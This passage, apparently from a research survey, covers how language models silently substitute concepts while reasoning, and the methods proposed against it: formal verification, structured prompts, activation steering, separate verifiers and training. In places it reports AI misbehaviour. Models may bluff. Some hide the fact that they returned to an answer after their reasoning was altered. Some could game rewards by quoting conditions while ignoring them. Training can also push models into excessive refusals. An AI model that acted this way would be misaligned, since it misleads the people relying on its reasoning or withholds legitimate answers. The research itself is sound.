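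One of the agent's errors is especially hard to see. The original statement is that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The formal version looks the same, but mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation full marks.

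Few of the newest models' rejected translations contained errors by the models. Most were rejected by mistake or because the textbook statement was defective. Zhang and colleagues didn't review the translations that the judge accepted, so the models' overall error rates could be higher. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public.

### Testing what follows from a statement

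Another approach, used in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), is to test the formal version against related claims. A model generates some claims that should follow from the original statement and some that should imply it. Lean then tests whether the formal version has the same relationships to those claims. Testing only the claims that should follow would miss a formal version that is stronger than the original, because it still implies everything the original does.

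The Goldbach example shows how this could work. The original conjecture implies that 20 is the sum of two primes, but the weakened version doesn't imply it. (Lean could still prove the claim directly, since 20 = 3 + 17. A useful test would need a consequence that Lean can't prove without the conjecture.)

On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful versions and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A judge model caught 63.3%, and checking only that the statement was well formed caught 41.2%. Mohammad and Sheikh call the mismatches "drift", though they don't have to develop gradually.

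The method works best for the four kinds of mismatch it targets, such as dropping a condition or reversing the order of "for every" and "there exists". It also has to translate its test claims into Lean, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the statement and the tests.

### Translating back into ordinary language

A model can also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. This resembles rebuilding a question from a chain of thought, and it can fail in a similar way. A translation of the weakened Goldbach statement should mention that subtraction stops at zero, but a careless model might leave this out and write "every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two primes", which restores the intended meaning and hides the mistake.

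*AIProver* (2026) reduces this risk by having two judge models compare the formal theorem with the original wording and, separately, with a trusted version in another formal language, where one exists. The judges accept renamed variables and equivalent reformulations, but not added assumptions or dropped conditions. The theorem has to pass both comparisons with both judges.

### Can logic check everyday reasoning?

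In principle, the same approach can check ordinary reasoning. A model translates the premises and each step into logical formulas, and a prover checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The prover receives only the formulas, so plausible wording, which misled some judge models, can't affect its check, though it can still lead the translating model to write the wrong formulas.

In the faulty argument about the car, for example, let Q be the quantity the question asks for, A the true average speed and M the average of the two speeds.

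| Translation of the premises | Does Q = 45 follow? | What happens to the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| A = 45 and Q = A | Yes | The translation hides it by using one symbol for both meanings |
| M = 45 and Q = A | No | The missing connection exposes it |
| M = 45, Q = A and M = A | Yes | It becomes a false premise that a reader could notice |

In the top row, the translation introduced the shift that the logical check was supposed to catch. The formal argument is valid, so the prover accepts it, even though the original argument is invalid.

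*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes instructions for people who judge such translations. A translation fails if it changes the meaning of a term, turns a possibility into a fact, or relies on a connecting fact that the source doesn't give. The added premise M = A is such a connecting fact. Translating "the drug may be safe" as "the drug is safe" would turn a possibility into a fact.

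The annotators also check that every key claim has a counterpart in the formal version, which would catch a dropped condition. They always compare the translation with the source problem. A reference formalisation is available only to help them understand the problem.

Everyday terms are harder to formalize than mathematical ones. Mathlib has a fixed definition of a prime number, but no comparable library defines "safe" or "effective" for a particular conversation. The translator has to choose a definition, and the prover will apply it consistently even if it isn't what the user meant.

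## What reduces drift?

Better prompts, changes to a model's activations, separate checking and extra training have each reduced errors related to drift. Nobody has shown that any of them reliably prevents silent concept substitution, because most tests used a single question or ordinary problems that are unlikely to trigger substitution.

| Method | What it changes | Closest test of substitution |
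|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | The instructions | One question about a car wash |
| Activation steering | The model's activations | Ordinary mathematics and science problems |
| Automatic interruptions | The text of the chain | 85 altered problems from ReasoningTrap |
| Separate verifier | What the model sees when it checks its work | Open Erdős problems, some of them ambiguous |
| Further training | The model itself | Problems with missing information |

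### A prompt that states the goal first

Hints about the wording helped only partly on ReasoningTrap. Another option is to make the model write down the goal before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt used STAR, a job-interview format, to make the model describe the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. The car wash in the question was 100 metres away, and Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

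| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and details about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and details | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The details about the user included that her car was parked in the driveway. STAR added no facts but helped much more than those details did.

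Jo attributes this to the Task step. The task was about the car in all 17 successful STAR replies, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three failures. This is plausible, but the model wrote both the task and the answer, so something else could have influenced both. Writing the Task line for the model, in some trials about the car and in others about the person, would test the explanation directly.

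Jo also found that the model corrected itself less often after making a mistake with STAR. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model almost always changed its answer in the versions without STAR. It changed its answer in two of the three failures with STAR and the role, but not in the one failure with STAR, the role and details. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

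### The same prompt among other instructions

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its prompt included STAR but had grown to more than 60 lines. Jo's March 2026 follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, compared this prompt with the original ten-line one on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short prompt succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. The long one succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

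Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk". It then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That explanation fits only some of the trials. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model didn't identify the constraint even after answering. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those counted as recommending driving. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and the experiment can't show which instruction caused the failures. The prompt did include the rule "ALWAYS answer the ACTUAL question asked", though mainly to warn against reusing prepared answers.

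Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR and how much to the newer model. Extended thinking was off in these trials.

### Why one question says little about others

A hundred trials of one question measure how consistently the model answers that question, not how many other questions the prompt would fix. If STAR fixed only half of all questions with a hidden constraint, a randomly chosen such question would still have an even chance of being fixed.

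Jo didn't include a matched version where walking is the better choice, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would also score 100%.

The car-wash question is also only one kind of trap. Li and colleagues combined four kinds of shortcut with five kinds of hidden constraint, and 15 of the 20 combinations produced natural everyday situations. Naming the goal may help when the goal mentions the missing object, but it's less clear that "Task: buy milk" would lead a model to account for the shop being closed. In Li and colleagues' matched pairs, instructions to list conditions or break down the goal had little effect.

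### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can use activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it is reasoning, instead of changing the prompt. The most detailed attempt to use it against drift is in the ICLR 2026 paper on reasoning drift by Zhang and colleagues, who use "drift" to mean that a model gets locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning.

They began with Math-Rollout, a dataset of mathematical reasoning chains. For each step in a chain, the dataset includes 100 alternative continuations, each marked as successful or unsuccessful. They labeled each step with one of eight functions: setting up the problem, planning, retrieving facts, computing, consolidating results, managing uncertainty, checking, or giving the final answer.

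Zhang and colleagues measured how often a new continuation reversed the outcome, from right to wrong or wrong to right. The rate was above 47% early in the chain and fell considerably later. They call this a "funnel effect" and conclude that the first few steps are decisive.

Some of this effect would appear even without drift. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts will have different outcomes half the time. Resampling from an early step is almost a fresh attempt, while resampling from a late step keeps most of the original work. The funnel therefore shows that outcomes become fixed as the chain grows, but it doesn't show that a particular early mistake fixed them.

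The sequence of functions is more informative. Failed chains often went straight from the question to planning, without setting up the problem, and tended to leave out steps that dealt with uncertainty. When they failed, the Llama model repeated the same function ("inertial drift"), while the Qwen model jumped between functions and often returned to earlier ones ("chaotic drift").

Of these patterns, a missing setup is the closest to concept substitution, because the setup is where a model restates the conditions. But the label records only whether a setup step exists, so a chain that began by wrongly describing the infertile rabbits as "temporarily infertile" would still count as having one.

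### How the steering works

The researchers collected pairs of alternative next steps, one better and one worse, that followed the same earlier text. They sorted the pairs by the function of the previous step, i, and of the next step, j. For each combination, they calculated a steering vector:

v(i→j) = average of (activations of the better step − activations of the worse step)

There are up to 72 of these vectors, one for each combination of nine starting points and eight next functions. The researchers also stored the average activations of the better and worse steps for each combination.

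While the model writes, the method compares its current activations with those averages at every token. If they are closer to the worse average than to the better one, the drift score is their cosine similarity to the worse average. Otherwise the score is zero. The method then adds a correction to the activations:

correction = sum over all j of score(i, j) × v(i→j)

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 to the worse average and 0.6 to the better one, and every other score is zero. The method adds 0.8 times the relevant vector. It would add the same amount if the similarities were 0.8 and 0.79, so it can adjust a borderline case as much as a clear one.

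The method doesn't retrain the reasoning model, but it needs a small classifier to label the functions. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests (one in two editions) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | With steering | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 14B | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 87.6% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.0% | 55.6% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
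| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.5% | 55.5% | 55.6% | 57.6% |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, amounts to solving about six more of the test's 30 problems. A simpler steering method raised the Llama model to 45.0% on the same test, so roughly half of that gain didn't require the detailed set of vectors. Matching the vectors to the functions still mattered. Choosing either the starting function or the next one at random left only a slight improvement, and choosing both at random made the model much worse.

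After steering, the models planned less at the very start, set up the problem more often and were more likely to express uncertainty. These changes might reduce misreadings, but the tests didn't include altered problems with a familiar wrong answer. The method also has trouble correcting drift late in a chain. Using it on a new subject would require labelling functions for that subject.

Steering can fail to carry over between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built 470 test items on 11 kinds of cognitive bias, including base-rate neglect. A vector that controlled bias in an ordinary model didn't transfer cleanly to its reasoning counterpart. This doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, because they adjusted their vector at every token, while Liu and Sreedhar added a fixed one. It does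 suggest that developers would need to retest vectors on each new model.

### Interrupting the chain

STARS, a method by Lee and colleagues, has been tested on problems much closer to concept substitution. It monitors a model's activations for sudden jumps from one token to the next. If a jump also reverses the direction of movement, STARS inserts a sentence into the chain. The usual sentence begins "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning" and prompts the model to check its new line of reasoning against the problem. If the activations resemble those at an earlier reversal, STARS instead inserts a warning that the reasoning is looping.

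The researchers tested STARS on 52 of ReasoningTrap's altered mathematics problems and 33 of its puzzles, with five runs of each.

| Model | Mathematics | With STARS | Puzzles | With STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 46.5% | 53.1% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 48.1% | 54.6% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 58.8% | 73.3% | 76.4% |

All six scores rose, but by only one to three problems each. Interrupting the model may also matter more than diagnosing the situation correctly. When the researchers swapped the two sentences, so that each appeared in the wrong situation, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 53.8% on the mathematics problems.

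A jump in the activations isn't a reliable sign of a problem. Of 151 jumps the researchers examined by hand, 73% were routine, such as the start of a calculation. STARS also does nothing unless a jump occurs, and a model could easily slide from one concept to a similar one without a jump. Sometimes the sentence STARS inserted supported a wrong change of direction.

### A separate verifier

A model can also check its work in a fresh context. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia has three parts that all use a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its attempt limit.

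Feng and colleagues chose this design because the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing once they separated its final output from its thinking and added suitable prompts. They offer two possible explanations:

- Training may encourage the model to guess or bluff.
- A long chain of thought may act as misleading support for a wrong solution, making it seem more probable than it is.

The second explanation fits the evidence that a model's earlier text influences what it writes next. But the researchers changed both the prompts and the text the model could see, so their observation doesn't support one explanation over the other. Showing the verifier the same solution with and without the thinking, under identical instructions, would help distinguish the two.

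The whole system works well on problems with a clear meaning. It scored 95.1% on 30 olympiad-level problems. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. It often reported failure instead of giving a bad answer.

Gemini Deep Think, using the same base model as Aletheia and about twice the computing power, solved only 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. This comparison favors Aletheia because the researchers chose those problems based on its success.

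A verifier can misread a question the same way the generator did, even if it never sees the generator's thinking. Aletheia's verifier approved all 50 solutions that were correct but answered problems Erdős hadn't meant to pose. Having the verifier write down its interpretation of the question before it sees the solution might help, as might using a different model as the verifier, but an ambiguous question could still mislead both models.

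Checking for contradictions doesn't catch all drift. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* describes "satisfiable drift", in which a system's record of the user's conditions stays consistent but its answer breaks one of them. For example, a user asks for a one-hour meeting that ends by noon. The system records both conditions correctly, then suggests starting at 11:30. The conditions don't contradict each other, so the error appears only when someone compares the answer with each of them. The study tested four open models on 816 problems.

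### Training a model to notice missing information

Training could reduce substitution without a special prompt or an extra checker. In the closest experiments, researchers train models not to invent a missing condition. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often notice that a problem lacks information but then make an assumption and answer anyway.

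Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. If it decides that the problem isn't, it has to stop. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for following this format and for acting on its own judgement. The main part of the reward depends on the result:

| Problem | Declines to answer | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
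| Information is missing | +1 | Not possible | 0 |
| Complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The penalty discourages the model from declining whenever a problem looks hard. Suppose the model thinks there is a chance q that information is missing, and it would solve a complete version with probability p. Its expected rewards are:

declining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

answering: (1 − q) × p

If p is 50%, declining pays only when q is above 60%. Without the penalty, it would pay whenever q was above 33%.

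Plain reinforcement learning on such problems, without the separate judgement, raised the rate at which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined to answer incomplete problems from 21.1% to 63.6%. However, the model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some problems it had identified as incomplete. With Judge-Then-Solve, models almost always declined to answer once they had detected missing information. Their performance on hard, complete mathematics problems didn't get worse and may have improved slightly.

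*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains models to ask early for information missing from a problem. The reward shrinks by a constant factor with each turn the model takes before asking. If the factor were 0.8, asking after two turns would earn 64% of the full reward. The model also loses reward if it asks for clarification when the problem is complete.

These methods address cases where a model invents a condition, but not cases where it replaces a stated one. A model that changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile" could then judge the rabbit problem answerable, solve the Fibonacci version and receive the full reward for consistency, losing only the reward for a correct answer.

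### Rewarding individual steps

A more direct approach is to reward each step for staying consistent with the problem. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) trains small models on physics problems by finding the first mistake in a solution and giving feedback suited to that type of mistake. Errors from misunderstanding the problem fell by up to 10.3%, but they became more common in one of the four models, Llama 3.2 3B. The paper suggests that the training concentrated on that model's main weakness, misapplied concepts, and as a side effect changed how it read problems.

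Misapplying concepts was the most persistent error in all four models. The feedback could supply the right physical principle, but the models didn't always apply it correctly.

*When Thinking Drifts* trains a video reasoning model by rewarding chains of thought whose claims match what the video shows, and the resulting model did consistently well on ten tests. A text version could reward chains for using the conditions in the prompt, but it would have to check the meaning of each claim, since a model could quote all the conditions and then ignore them.

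Grading reasoning steps during training doesn't necessarily make a model less rigid. Jang and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including Satori-7B and Eurus-PRIME, whose training rewarded parts of the reasoning process as well as the answer. The models these two were trained from still did better in most comparisons on altered problems, although the scoring tended to favour the starting models.

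Another option is to train models to restart on their own, rather than restarting them from outside as adaptive restart does. *Re²* (2026) trains a model to abandon a chain that seems unreliable and solve the problem afresh. On problems it couldn't solve, the trained model almost always opted for another attempt instead of giving a wrong answer. But if a model has substituted a different question and its reasoning still seems reliable, nothing prompts it to restart.

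### What the training can cost

Training a model to be careful can make it too cautious. *FaithRL* (2026) points out that some developers treat every question a model consistently gets wrong as unanswerable, then train the model to refuse it. This can increase refusals and weaken reasoning, because a question can be hard and still contain all the information needed to answer it.

Training can also weaken the link between the written chain and the answer. *RFEval* (2026) altered models' reasoning and found that some returned to the correct answer without acknowledging the change. It suggests that rewarding only correct answers can encourage this. Rewarding chains for appearing to stick to the question could have a similar effect, because a model could keep the original wording while changing the calculation.

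*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a trade-off between mathematical reasoning and following instructions, and models complied less as their chains of thought grew longer. Shortening the chains to keep a model on task could therefore weaken it on problems that need long solutions.

The drawback most specific to reducing drift is the loss of useful reformulations, which no study appears to have measured. A reward for staying close to the original wording would penalise a model for replacing x² with y in a difficult equation, or for using the harmonic mean to find an average speed. The results for Judge-Then-Solve are mildly reassuring, since hard mathematics often requires restating the problem, but that method doesn't penalise restatements. A proper test would involve training a model to keep to the stated conditions, then trying it on new problems where the familiar restatement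 is wrong and on others that are very hard to solve without a correct one.
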